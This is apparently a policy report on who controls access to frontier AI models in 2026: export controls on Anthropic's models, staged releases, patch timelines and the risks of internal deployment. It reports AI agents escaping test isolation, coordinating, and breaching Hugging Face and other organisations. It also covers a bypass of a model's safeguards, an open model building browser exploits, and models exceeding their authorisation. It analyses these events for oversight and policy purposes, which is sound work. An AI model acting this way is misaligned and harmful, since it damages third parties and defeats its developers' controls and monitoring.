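Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered* reports that an early version of Mythos Preview found 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox, which Mozilla fixed in Firefox 150 in April 2026. Mozilla fixed 423 Firefox security bugs from all sources that month, compared with 31 in April 2025, according to Buntz (2026), in *Who has access to Claude Mythos-tier models (and beyond) will redefine cybersecurity*. A project would need 8.7 months to fix 271 flaws at the 2025 rate, but 0.6 months at the 2026 rate.

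The table assumes that finding the flaws takes one month and that users need another month to install the fixes, except in the last row, where they update once a year. The rate of 100 fixes a month is also an assumption.

| Project | Find, fix and install | If open models match after 4 months | If they match after 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 423 fixes a month | 2.6 months | 1.4 months to spare | 4.4 months to spare |
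| 100 fixes a month | 4.7 months | 0.7 months late | 2.3 months to spare |
| 31 fixes a month | 10.7 months | 6.7 months late | 3.7 months late |
| 423 fixes a month, yearly updates | 13.6 months | 9.6 months late | 6.6 months late |

A lag of seven months instead of four changes the outcome only in the second row. With either lag, the fastest project finishes in time and the last two finish too late. For most of these projects, the result depends on how quickly they fix flaws and users install the fixes, not on the exact lag.

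The example is simplified. Maintainers can start fixing flaws before they have found them all, and every fix that users install in time helps, even if other fixes come too late. Mozilla's 2025 rate also reflects how few flaws it had found, so it could probably have fixed more. The flaws also vary in seriousness, and Buntz reports that only three of the 271 warranted their own entries in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities.

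Few projects could fix flaws as quickly as Mozilla. More than 100 people contributed code to release those fixes, according to Help Net Security's *What Mozilla learned running an AI security bug hunting pipeline on Firefox* (2026). Mozilla's *Hardening Firefox with Anthropic’s Red Team* describes how Mozilla's engineers began adding fixes within hours of Anthropic reporting an earlier set of flaws.

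Anthropic's partners had the same problem on a larger scale. If they had started on their first 10,000 serious flaws on 2 June, they would have had to fix about 150 a day to finish by 7 August, nearly 11 times Firefox's rate in April. To finish by 7 November, they would have had to fix about 63 a day. Either a longer lag or more engineers would have helped them considerably.

### Why a published fix can help attackers

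The formula leaves out the danger that publishing a fix can reveal the flaw it removes. Anyone can compare the old and new code of an open-source program and may be able to work out what the flaw was, while users remain vulnerable until they update.

In October 2026 Epoch AI tested whether an open model could exploit this delay. GLM-5.3 turned published Firefox fixes into working attacks against six releases whose users had not yet received the updates, for roughly $1,000 each. *Открытая ИИ-модель GLM 5.3 научилась вскрывать браузер Firefox* (2026) reports that the model needed 12 to 48 hours per release. Each attack also relied on a previously unpublished flaw, which Mozilla fixed on 27 October after Epoch reported it. A similar attempt on Chrome failed after about $100,000 had been spent.

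GLM-5.3 did this while trailing the best closed models by six to seven months on Epoch's cyber index, so an open model can be dangerous without matching a restricted one. Once a fix is public, defenders may have only days to install it, even if open models are still months behind.

More capable models make the delay even riskier. Anthropic tested Mythos Preview on 18 recent Firefox security fixes, and it built eight working exploits without human help. Publishing thousands of fixes quickly could therefore expose people who update slowly. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* cites a critic of open release who points out that a ransomware group can change tactics in a week, while a hospital can't.

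Maintainers can reduce the risk. Mozilla plans to avoid publishing fixes for different layers of Firefox's defences at the same time, so that an attacker who learns of one flaw gets fewer clues to the next, according to Thomas's *Firefox : pourquoi Mozilla veut éviter de publier certains correctifs en même temps*. Redesigning software can give longer protection. Mythos Preview repeatedly tried to escape Firefox's isolated processes by a method that had worked for human researchers in previous years, but an earlier design change blocked every attempt. Defenders who use a head start to make such changes may keep the benefit after open models catch up.

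### What evidence would settle the dispute

Supporters of closed access and of open release could resolve much of this disagreement with three kinds of data.

Misuse rates are one measure of how well access restrictions hold. Developers could publish how many accounts they closed for serious misuse, how long each had been active, and how many cases outsiders discovered first. Separate figures for public services and vetted programmes would show whether vetting reduces misuse. Independent examiners would need to check the numbers, because a developer that searches less thoroughly for misuse will report less of it. Researchers would also need to trace which models attackers used in a sample of real computer break-ins, because misuse of downloaded models doesn't appear in developers' server logs.

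Patch rates would show whether defenders benefit from the delay. Developers and maintainers could report the share of flaws found with a restricted model that were fixed after 30, 90 and 180 days, and the share of users who had installed each fix. The case for restricting access first would be strong if most users of important software had the fixes before open models caught up. Otherwise, a longer restriction would mainly deny the model to excluded defenders, unless governments or companies also paid for more repair work.

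Testers need to measure how long open models lag behind the frontier on each dangerous capability, including biology. They should measure the lag from the date of each major jump instead of reporting an average. They should also record when open models become good enough to cause a particular harm, which may be well before they match the frontier. Figures from public institutes would persuade more people than figures from the companies, since critics quoted by Tom's Hardware suspect that American developers warn about Chinese open models partly because those models undercut their prices.

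## What happened when the US government decided who got access

In June 2026 the US government took over some of the access decisions that Anthropic and OpenAI had been making. Officials used export law against Anthropic and made an informal request to OpenAI, although no statute required federal approval and the president had just signed an order that ruled out mandatory licensing. The episode lasted about five weeks and is the best evidence so far on whether a government controls access better than a developer.

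| Date in 2026 | What the government did | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| 2 June | Invited developers to share new models before release | Agencies had 60 days to design the process |
| 12 June | Required a licence for foreign access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Anthropic disabled both models for everyone |
| 26 June | Exempted selected US institutions from the licence for Mythos 5, and had OpenAI limit GPT-5.6 Sol | More than 100 institutions could use Mythos 5, and about 20 customers could use Sol |
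| 30 June | Lifted the controls on both Anthropic models | Fable 5 returned on 1 July |
| 9 July | Had completed its evaluation of Sol | OpenAI released Sol to the public |
| 1 August | Reached the deadline for its review framework | The White House said the framework was ready but kept it secret |

### The executive order of 2 June

The White House planned to sign an order on AI security on 21 May but postponed the ceremony over concerns that the order could hurt American competitiveness. Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models* reports that the final version cut the proposed review period from 90 days to 30.

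The White House order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, told agencies to develop classified tests of AI models' cyber abilities. The director of the National Security Agency would use the tests to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". Agencies also had to design a voluntary framework under which a developer could give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days and work with officials to select "trusted partners" for early access. The 30 days come before those partners get the model, so the public could wait considerably longer.

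This part of the order does not authorise a mandatory licence or permit for releasing an AI model, and the order gives companies no rights they can enforce against the government in court. In *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security*, Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) found no penalties for developers that don't take part, but warned that these developers might be at a disadvantage when seeking government contracts.

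Agencies had not yet built this process when Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June.

### The letter to Anthropic

At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. According to *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*, a Bloomberg report in The Straits Times, Anthropic now needed a licence to provide either model to any foreign destination, or to a foreign person anywhere. It faced criminal and civil penalties if it disobeyed.

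According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the ban also covered the company's own foreign employees. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for all customers that evening but kept its other models available.

Bloomberg and Reuters both saw the letter but described its reasoning differently. Bloomberg reported that Lutnick gave no basis for the restrictions. Reuters reported that he warned of an unacceptable risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern would obtain the models (iTnews, *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*). Both accounts can be right if Lutnick named a legal category of risk but gave no facts to support it. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* notes that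 he did not explain which military-intelligence uses the models made possible.

Banning foreign users was also a poor way to address a problem with safeguards, since an American criminal can get round a filter as easily as a foreign one. If Anthropic had been able to check nationality, the ban would have let an American criminal keep using Fable but cut off a British engineer at Anthropic who was trying to fix the filter.

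### Two accounts of the safeguard problem

The government acted after Amazon researchers reported a way around some of Fable's cybersecurity safeguards. Reddie (2026) writes in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, passed the information to officials. Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, so it had little obvious reason to exaggerate the problem.

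David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, has given the fullest public version of the government's case, which *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) summarises. According to Sacks, officials asked Anthropic to fix the weakness or withdraw Fable, Anthropic refused, and the government reluctantly turned to export controls. He considered the weakness serious enough to make a cyber weapon operable, and accused Anthropic of putting its consumer product before safety.

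Anthropic replied that the bypass was narrow and had revealed only a few minor, known flaws. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) later gave more detail, including that Fable had in one case written code showing how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic's first statement had not mentioned this code. But in Anthropic's tests of other models, several less capable ones found the same flaws, and all of them could produce the same demonstration. On this evidence, the bypass gave attackers nothing they couldn't already get from other models.

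The two sides were partly assessing different risks. Anthropic measured the marginal risk of one particular bypass, based on what the researchers had obtained with it. The government could reasonably worry about what someone might obtain next, because Fable and Mythos 5 share an underlying model and Anthropic relied on safeguards to make it fit for public use. A small gap in those safeguards could be an early sign of a larger one. Anthropic said that no tester had found a universal bypass, meaning one that unlocks a wide range of harmful abilities, but it expected someone eventually would.

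Most outside experts who spoke publicly supported Anthropic. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and specialists signed an open letter asking the government to lift the restrictions. Alex Stamos, a former Facebook security chief who had reviewed an analysis of Amazon's research, told reporters that almost nobody in the industry saw a factual basis for the order, according to AsiaOne's *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (2026). Anthropic says that CAISI researchers tested its old and new safeguards and agreed they were extraordinarily strong.

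It is harder to judge whether Anthropic refused to fix the problem before the order. Anthropic did not address Sacks's claim in its statement of 12 June or its account of 30 June. If officials had asked for a fix and set a reasonable deadline, the order was much less hasty than it appeared.

During the suspension, Anthropic worked with the government to train a new filter that blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. The filter also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary programming. The government lifted the controls afterwards, but this doesn't show which side was right, because the repair may have been necessary or officials may have accepted a minor one to end a damaging dispute.

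### Whether answering a prompt is an export

Lutnick's letter was an "is informed" letter. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that administers export controls, uses these letters to tell a particular company that it now needs a licence for a certain kind of transaction. The requirement applies immediately, without the public consultation that a general rule normally involves, and the government doesn't publish the letter.

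These letters were already common in the chip trade. BIS sent them to Nvidia in 2025 about exports to China, according to HSF Kramer (2026), and Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) says they often precede public restrictions. But Just Security calls the breadth of the Anthropic order unprecedented. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) says the order was the first known use of export controls on a particular frontier model.

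The order also relied on the idea of a deemed export. If a company in California shows controlled chip designs to an Indian engineer who is not a permanent US resident, the law treats this as an export to India, even though the designs never leave California.

The rule is harder to apply to a hosted model. Suppose a user in Paris asks Fable to summarise a report. Only the summary leaves Anthropic's servers. Rozenshtein considers three things that the government might count as an export:

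- **The weights.** They fit export law best because they are the technology itself, but the user in Paris never receives them. A control on weights would mainly affect foreign employees who work with the files.
- **The answer.** Export rules cover information needed to develop or use controlled items, so instructions for a cyberattack might qualify. A summary of an ordinary report would not.
- **Access to the running model.** This theory would cover every foreign user, but it has the weakest support in existing law.

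Harvard Law Review gives several reasons to doubt the access theory. BIS said in 2016 that potential access to technology does not count as receiving it. It has also treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules. And the deemed-export rule covers source code, which programmers write and read, but excludes object code, the version a computer runs, even though experts can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it. In January 2026 the House passed a bill to bring foreign remote access under export law. Rozenshtein infers that the House thought the bill necessary because export controls had not traditionally covered access to software running on American servers.

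The government's best reply is that access may transfer much of the technology through distillation, which means training another model on the first model's answers. Anthropic has made a similar argument about Chinese developers, so it would be awkward for the company to dismiss the point in court. But distillation requires a great many answers, so it is a better reason to limit bulk use than to stop one person from asking for a summary.

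Just Security has also argued that access to a model can by itself give controlled information to the wrong people, for example if the model writes code for a missile guidance system. That argument would justify controls on such answers, but Lutnick's letter required a licence for the models themselves.

Harvard Law Review also found a mismatch between the order and the rules Lutnick cited. One rule covers military-intelligence users from specified countries, whereas the order covered all foreign nationals. Another lets agencies set interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security but does not settle whether remote access is an export.

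On 23 June a company called Legion Legaltech challenged the order in a federal court in Washington. The government lifted the controls a week later, which may have made the case moot.

### The limited releases of 26 June

After two weeks of daily talks, Lutnick allowed Anthropic to provide Mythos 5 to more than 100 US institutions named in an annex to a new letter. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) reports that the permission covered foreign employees of both these institutions and Anthropic. Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had committed to working with the government on standards and releases.

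The letter did not mention Fable, so Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, returned first. That order made some sense because the government knew which institutions would use Mythos 5, whereas any member of the public could use Fable. But ordinary users had to wait for a model whose safeguards Anthropic considered stronger than those of any model already on the market.

On the same day, OpenAI announced a limited preview of its GPT-5.6 models, including its flagship, Sol. According to OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), the government had asked it to begin with a small group of trusted partners. OpenAI agreed because it thought this was the best path to a wider release within weeks. But it objected to making such a process the long-term default, because the process kept the best tools from users, businesses and cyber defenders.

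OpenAI wrote that it had shared the partners' participation with the government, which may just mean that officials saw a list. But The Next Web (2026), citing Bloomberg, reports that the government approved access customer by customer. OpenAI did not name the roughly 20 customers, so outsiders couldn't tell whether officials had rejected anyone.

CAISI then evaluated Sol, and OpenAI sent technical staff to Washington to answer its questions. Quartz reports that the restrictions went beyond the voluntary review in the June order and produced a "government-curated access list". OpenAI released Sol to the public on 9 July, 13 days after the preview began.

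HSF Kramer asks how voluntary a review can be after the government has used export controls against another developer. OpenAI had just seen Anthropic lose two models in one evening, so it could consider the same treatment possible even if officials never threatened it.

### Reports that officials were choosing recipients

On 17 July, CNBC's *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026) reported that the administration had begun to dictate which companies could use new frontier models, citing two unnamed people familiar with the matter. One said that the government would have to explicitly approve the partners selected for future releases. The companies running Glasswing and Daybreak would then no longer decide alone who could join.

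A White House official denied that the government approves private companies' releases, saying that testing was voluntary and that companies had full control over the "timing and scope of releases". The denial does not directly cover the selection of partners, although "scope" could include it.

CNBC linked the change to Gold Eagle, a new clearinghouse for software flaws. The June order had asked agencies to create a clearinghouse to find flaws and coordinate repairs, but gave it no authority over access to models. A separate passage allowed agencies to help developers choose partners, but only within the voluntary framework. If CNBC's sources were right, officials had made this voluntary cooperation mandatory.

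Unnamed sources can't settle this question, but the government has a narrower, confirmed role: it takes part in the joint review of applications for the top tier of Anthropic's cybersecurity programme. Anthropic's published conditions don't describe a joint review for the two lower tiers.

### The August framework and what has applied since

The voluntary framework was due on 1 August. On 3 August, *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the White House would not disclose the framework's contents, who had seen it or when companies would use it. The administration still had not published it in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

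Some secrecy is reasonable because attackers could learn from the classified tests. But a government can publish deadlines, criteria for choosing partners and a procedure for complaints without revealing the test questions. If these rules are secret, developers can't plan releases around them, and customers can't tell whether the government or the developer caused a delay.

The White House accord of September does not fill this gap. Mediafax's *Casa Albă stabilește termene pentru companiile AI care au semnat acordul* lists the accord's deadlines, which cover how companies supervise their models but not who may receive a new model or how a company could challenge a restriction. Congress has enacted none of the bills that would put approval into law, and the government still has the export powers it used in June.

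### Speed and cost

The June order weakens one argument for letting developers decide who gets access, which is that governments act too slowly. CEPA, a think tank that studies US-European relations, writes that officials shut down a model within 24 hours of a company's complaint. A government that already has the legal power can therefore act about as fast as a developer.

But the government depended on Anthropic for almost everything after the order. Anthropic had to turn off the models, examine the weakness with Amazon, train the new filter and help officials test it. Being able to stop a model quickly is valuable only if officials can also tell quickly when to stop it and when to let it return.

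The controls lasted 18 days. In *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, Rasser (2026) blames the lack of a standard review process and proportionate remedies. For example, the government could have given Anthropic 48 hours to block the reported technique, or asked it to send all of Fable's cybersecurity requests to a weaker model until the repair was ready. Either measure would have preserved uses such as translation and research, though neither would have worked if Anthropic really had refused to cooperate.

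Defenders also lost time, because the US institutions on Lutnick's list waited 14 days for Mythos 5. AISI estimated that open-weight models take four to seven months to match a closed model's cyber skills. By that estimate, 14 days is roughly 7% to 12% of the defenders' head start. The real loss was probably smaller, because the order did not affect Anthropic's other models.

The restrictions on Sol were less disruptive. No customer lost a tool already in use, and CAISI could examine the model while a small group tried it. OpenAI still lost almost two weeks of wider sales, and excluded defenders had to wait for access.

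### Standard of evidence and reasons given

A regulator facing a possible catastrophe can't always wait for proof. On 12 June officials had a report from a credible company about a model that the public had used for only three days. A short pause to investigate would have been defensible even if the report later proved exaggerated.

The case for the order weakened as more evidence appeared. Anthropic's comparison tests suggested that the reported abilities were still available from GPT-5.5 and other models after Fable was removed. The government has published no tests that contradict this. Anthropic also argued that every safeguard in the industry has narrow bypasses, so if any such bypass justified a recall, no developer could release a new model.

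Officials and developers had no agreed scale for judging how serious a bypass was. Anthropic has since started drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It would consider how much a bypass adds to existing tools, how many kinds of attack it enables, how easily someone could turn it into an attack, and how hard it is to discover. The June bypass would score low on the first point if Anthropic's tests are right. A shared scale would help, but officials shouldn't adopt it without independent advice, because the companies that are designing it would also be subject to it.

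The government explained itself poorly throughout. Anthropic says that officials gave it only verbal evidence of the bypass. When Lutnick announced the end of the controls, he wrote that the government had worked to ensure Fable's "alignment" with US interests, according to Bove (2026). Other developers therefore had little idea what had been wrong or how to avoid a similar order. Just Security suggested that Commerce disclose the nature of the threat, the steps needed to remove it and whether other models had the same weakness.

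### Appeal

In his letter, Lutnick told Anthropic how to apply for a licence, but it would have to apply to the department that had imposed the restriction. In practice, Anthropic negotiated, and its staff held virtual meetings with officials almost every day. After the controls ended, it promised the government earlier access to important models, along with dedicated staff and computing power for joint research.

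These promises may improve safety, and Anthropic says they build on work it was already doing. But a company whose best products are offline is in a weak position to refuse. An independent reviewer could have decided whether the evidence justified the order without also asking Anthropic for future cooperation.

Transformer's *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer*, whose author supports government oversight of AI, criticises the administration for using the "least answerable instrument it had". Anthropic likewise says the government should be able to block unsafe models, but through a transparent process set by law.

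Customers had even less recourse. They could not apply for a place on the list of approved institutions under published criteria. Customers whom a developer turns away have no outside appeal either, so government control did not create this problem. It did move the decision to officials whom voters can hold to account, at least in principle, but voters can't do that without knowing whom the officials rejected and why.

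### Equal treatment and the Defense Department dispute

The government was already in a serious conflict with Anthropic before June. Earlier in 2026, Anthropic refused to let the US military use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. In February the Defense Department (which the administration calls the Department of War) designated the company a supply chain risk. Reuters describes this as putting Anthropic on a national security blacklist. Anthropic was still fighting the designation in court when it received Lutnick's letter.

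Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth welcomed the export order, writing that "every passing day proves" that the Pentagon had been right to remove Anthropic. His comment shows that a senior official saw the two disputes as connected, but it doesn't show that Lutnick acted because of the Pentagon dispute.

The government's different treatment of Anthropic and OpenAI also raises suspicion. It legally restricted Anthropic but made a request to OpenAI. It did not restrict GPT-5.5, which Anthropic says could do what Fable had done in Amazon's report. Rozenshtein writes that officials reportedly had no plans for similar controls on comparable models.

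Some of this has innocent explanations. Fable was already public when officials learned of the bypass, while OpenAI could still limit Sol before its launch. Officials also had a specific complaint about Fable, and OpenAI agreed to their request. The restrictions on Sol show that the government slowed down OpenAI as well as Anthropic. The government's failure to act on GPT-5.5 is harder to explain if officials were concerned about what a user could obtain, but easier if they feared that further bypasses would unlock the stronger model behind Fable.

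Without written rules, officials could not easily show that they had treated Anthropic fairly, even if they had. Representative Lori Trahan objected that appointees were deciding company by company who could use the newest models, with no law, process or oversight. Developers can also treat customers unfairly for commercial reasons, as the disputes over Windsurf and Cursor suggest. A government that takes over decisions about access may replace commercial motives with political ones.

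### Effect abroad

The order cut off users in allied countries along with those in China and Russia. The first exemption helped only US institutions, and European officials said they were frustrated at depending on decisions in Washington, according to Semafor. CEPA concludes that allied governments can't rely on American frontier models for their own operations, because the US has shown it can cut off access.

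The government may have had information that Anthropic lacked. Semafor reports that officials worried about Mythos reaching partners too closely linked to China, reportedly including a South Korean telecommunications company. Intelligence agencies are better able than a software company to investigate such links. This supports a government role in vetting foreign recipients, but not a ban on every foreign user.

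Companies with international staff also faced practical problems. Greenberg Traurig advised them to find every internal tool, including automated ones, that sent requests to the restricted models and check whether foreign employees could use it. If a rule based on nationality lasted, a business might choose a less capable model just to avoid these checks.

Cutting off foreign customers may also encourage them to adopt Chinese models. Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on the day of CNBC's report, and Sacks warned that the US would lose the AI race if it slowed itself down with rules that others did not follow. There is no good evidence yet on how many customers switched because of the June order.

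### Records that would settle the dispute

Tech Policy Press observes that most of the public record is second-hand, and much of it comes from parties with an interest in the outcome. It also warns that one-off orders can accumulate into a set of rules that nobody designed as a whole. Several records would allow a fairer judgement:

- **Amazon's report and the government's tests of the bypass**, with dangerous details removed, would show how much Fable added to what other models could do.
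- **Messages between officials and Anthropic before 5:21 p.m. on 12 June** would show whether the company refused to make a repair and how long it had to respond.
- **Tests of GPT-5.5 and similar models from the same weeks** would show whether officials checked for the same weakness elsewhere.
- **Internal legal advice** would reveal how Commerce justified treating access as an export and why it covered all foreign nationals.
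- **The lists of approved and rejected customers for Mythos 5 and Sol**, with reasons, would show who made the choices and whether they followed consistent criteria.
- **The August framework** would show whether the government has since adopted deadlines, standards of evidence and a way to appeal.

Congressional committees can demand many of these records, and Democrats will control the committees in both houses from January 2027. The committees could examine classified tests in private and publish a summary. Legion Legaltech's lawsuit might also reveal the legal advice, if the court lets the case continue after the end of the controls.

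## Whether release is the right point of control

The restrictions of June 2026 mostly decided which customers could use a model. Within Anthropic, Lutnick's order cut off only foreign employees. Staged release, trusted-access programmes and most licensing proposals are also based on the assumption that the danger begins when outsiders can use a model. But a developer may use a model for months before releasing it, and in 2026 AI agents broke into other companies' computers during tests run by the agents' developers.

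### Use inside the company

*AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025), a report from Apollo Research, defines internal deployment as making an AI system available only to the organisation that developed it. Stix and colleagues expect companies to use their most advanced systems internally first, and perhaps never to release some of them. AI researchers are scarce and expensive, so a model that does part of their work helps a company build its next model sooner. That next model can then do more of the work, and the company pulls further ahead. Selling such models would also show competitors what they can do.

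Companies were already moving in this direction when the report appeared, and they have since gone further. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying that Claude was "playing this very active role in designing the next Claude".

Stix and colleagues describe two dangers. The first is scheming, in which a model covertly pursues goals its developer did not intend. A company that unknowingly gave such a model research work would also give it computing power and a chance to influence the model that succeeds it. The second is that a company could gain great economic and political power from models that the public and the government don't know about. Both are scenarios, and Stix and colleagues acknowledge that outsiders know little about how companies use their models internally.

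The same weights can be more dangerous inside a company than outside it. Kwon and Casper point out that developers often use "helpful-only" versions internally, which comply with any request. An internal system may also be able to change the company's code or start training runs, which no customer's chatbot can do. But its users are employees the company knows, so the risk that criminals will ask a model for help with a weapon begins mainly at release, unless someone steals the weights. Release is a much worse point of control for the risk that a model will act against its developer's wishes.

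### The break-in at Hugging Face

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes most of the July attack to a research model that the company never intended to release. OpenAI's agents were taking a cybersecurity test of 898 tasks, 198 of which its models had never solved. OpenAI had meant to keep them offline and apart from one another, but they found ways to communicate and reach the internet, then searched other companies' systems for help in passing the test. METR counted about 1,200 agents exchanging messages, of which about 700 joined the attack. Other agents recognised that the attack was wrong and declined to take part.

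The agents took control of servers at Hugging Face and obtained a limited amount of private data. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July without knowing who was responsible, and OpenAI came forward five days later, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

Agents running GPT-5.6 Sol also took part and copied some private data to a public page. OpenAI had released Sol two days before the agents entered Hugging Face's systems. The government's review had limited who could use Sol during its preview, but not how OpenAI used it in tests. On 26 June, the day OpenAI announced that preview, agents in the company's research systems gained administrator access to an internal service.

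OpenAI's description of the main model changed. In July the company referred to a model "even more capable" than Sol that had not yet been released, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). In August it described a model of comparable scale to Sol that was for internal use only. A pre-release review would eventually have covered a model awaiting release, though too late to prevent the attack, but would never have covered one kept for internal use.

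OpenAI ran the test with fewer safeguards than it gives its public models, to find out what the models could do. It later found that the agents' tendency to compromise infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold when they ran with ChatGPT's usual software and instructions. An examiner who tested only the public version would have seen much safer behaviour.

OpenAI also concluded that its current monitoring system would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. The company had used hindsight from the incident to improve that system, which weakens this evidence. In late May, before the breach, an internal team saw agents exchanging messages and using the internet without permission, but the leaders who handled a related security problem in early July did not understand how significant the messages were. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging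 Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI failed to act on several such signs.

### Breaches at other developers

On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that Claude Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an internal model had breached three organisations during tests dating back to April. Anthropic had set up the tests incorrectly. In one case, Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that ran on 15 systems. Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident in September. Meta and Google have also disclosed breaches during tests.

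| Model | Released? | Access rule | Effect on the developer's own tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's research model | No, and OpenAI did not plan to release it | None | None |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Yes, two days before the break-in | Voluntary government review before release | None |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Yes, by the time of the disclosure | Anthropic's terms for customers | None |
| Claude Mythos 5 | To selected users from June | Anthropic's vetting, and for part of June a federal export order | The order barred foreign employees from using the model, but did not stop testing |
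| Anthropic's internal model | No | None | None |

A release rule would not have covered the tests at Meta and Google either, whether or not the models were already on sale. These incidents show that a model can harm outsiders before any outsider can use it. They are weaker evidence of the dangers Stix and colleagues had in mind. Attempts to pass a test can explain nearly everything OpenAI's agents did, and there is no sign of a long-term plan against the company. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, quoted in Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026), understates the problem when he describes a system that "was directed to do something, and then did it". OpenAI had directed the agents to attack test software, but they attacked a real company.

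### Pauses and a shelved release

In August 2026 OpenAI announced that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. It kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August while staff worked on security and the models' behaviour. On 20 September an agent in another training run got past OpenAI's internet restrictions and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run, and by 25 September it had also paused all other training, evaluation and tool use with its most capable models.

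Three days later the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. In internal tests, the model had not reliably kept to what it was authorised to do.

Shelving the release protected customers from a model that might exceed its instructions. It did not by itself stop OpenAI's staff from running the model, and a model that exceeds its instructions is also dangerous inside the company. The September pause did restrict internal use, but OpenAI continued working on the series, and by December AISI had tested a newer model, GPT-6.2 Astra.

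A release decision controls how many people can use a model and gives the developer a financial reason to fix faults that delay sales. But withholding a model can also hide its faults. Kwon and Casper note that customers, researchers and journalists provide information about a public model but not about an internal one. A law that blocked unsafe releases but ignored internal use could therefore leave a company using its most worrying model where nobody else could examine it.

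Anthropic also paused some of its riskier training for several weeks after its own incidents. In November Amodei wrote that the company had delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment, according to Common Dreams. All these pauses were voluntary, so the companies decided when to end them.

### How rules reach internal use

Some laws and bills do cover internal use, but they differ in what they require.

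| Rule | What it requires for internal use | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | A published plan for managing the risks, a review before "extensive" internal use, and confidential quarterly summaries to the state | The law doesn't define "extensive", and the state gets no underlying test data |
| EU AI Act and code of practice | Risk assessment throughout a model's life, and reports of serious incidents even if the model is never released | Detailed reports on a model are due only when the developer puts it on the market |
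| SAFE AI Act draft | Government tests before internal use | Harm can occur during training or the tests themselves |
| AI Kill Switch Act | The ability to shut down a system that the company offers to others | It leaves out models kept inside the company and incidents during structured tests |

California's summaries could give the state early warning, but only of problems that the company has noticed and chooses to describe accurately. OpenAI's agents were already evading its controls in May and June, but a summary would have left this out if the people writing it had known as little about it as the leaders who handled the July security problem. New York's RAISE Act also requires large developers to register. Officials can use the registrations to identify which companies to watch, but Kwon and Casper note that they don't show which models those companies use.

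The EU's code of practice is a set of commitments that developers can sign to show that they comply with the AI Act. Kwon and Casper think the Act covers most internal use, because it applies to systems that a company puts into service for itself. No case has tested this reading, and a model used only in an American office might not be covered. The developer also judges whether a change to a model is large enough to require a new assessment. Several small changes could each seem unimportant but together make the model much more capable.

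The SAFE AI Act comes closest to licensing internal use. But the agents at OpenAI first misbehaved during training, and they attacked Hugging Face during the kind of test that such a law would require. A check before internal use would have come too late unless the law also governed how companies contain models during training and testing. The draft's government examiners might notice such problems if they could watch the training and testing.

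The AI Kill Switch Act (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) would let the Homeland Security Secretary change which companies and systems it covers. The Secretary could perhaps add unreleased models, but has no similar power over the exclusion for tests. Officials might argue that agents that had reached Hugging Face were no longer in a test. The bill's definition of red-teaming, a form of testing that imitates an attacker, requires a "controlled environment", but its wider exclusion for "other structured testing" does not, so OpenAI would have a good reply.

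The July text of the FRONTIER Act, from Lori Trahan's office, has a narrower exclusion. Its incidents include a model evading its developer's controls, except in a test designed to provoke that behaviour. OpenAI's test invited the agents to exploit software, but not to evade OpenAI's own controls, so the break-in might have counted as an incident. However, the bill defines "deploy" as making a model available to a third party, so any duty triggered by deployment would not apply to a model kept inside the company.

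Other proposals would impose controls before release. The Sanders and Casar bill would require government permission to develop certain advanced models, according to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*. Anthropic's draft would let a judge halt a model's use as well as its release, but its ban on suspensions by other agencies would also cover internal use and development, according to Reuters' *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*.

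### The objection that internal oversight is intrusive

A release is a public event on a known date, while internal use often begins gradually. An engineer tries a new model on one task, colleagues start using it, and a few weeks later the company relies on it. Kwon and Casper acknowledge that the same work can be both research and everyday use, and that a badly designed rule could burden legitimate research. If a company needed permission for each new version, it might test fewer versions, including those meant to be safer.

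Inspectors, like outside evaluators, would add to the risk of leaks, and they couldn't be sure they had seen everything. A regulator can demand documents about a model only if it knows the model exists. Thierer adds that companies may do the minimum a rule requires and stop competing on safety. He also doubts that the government could use a kill switch quickly enough to stop most cyberattacks.

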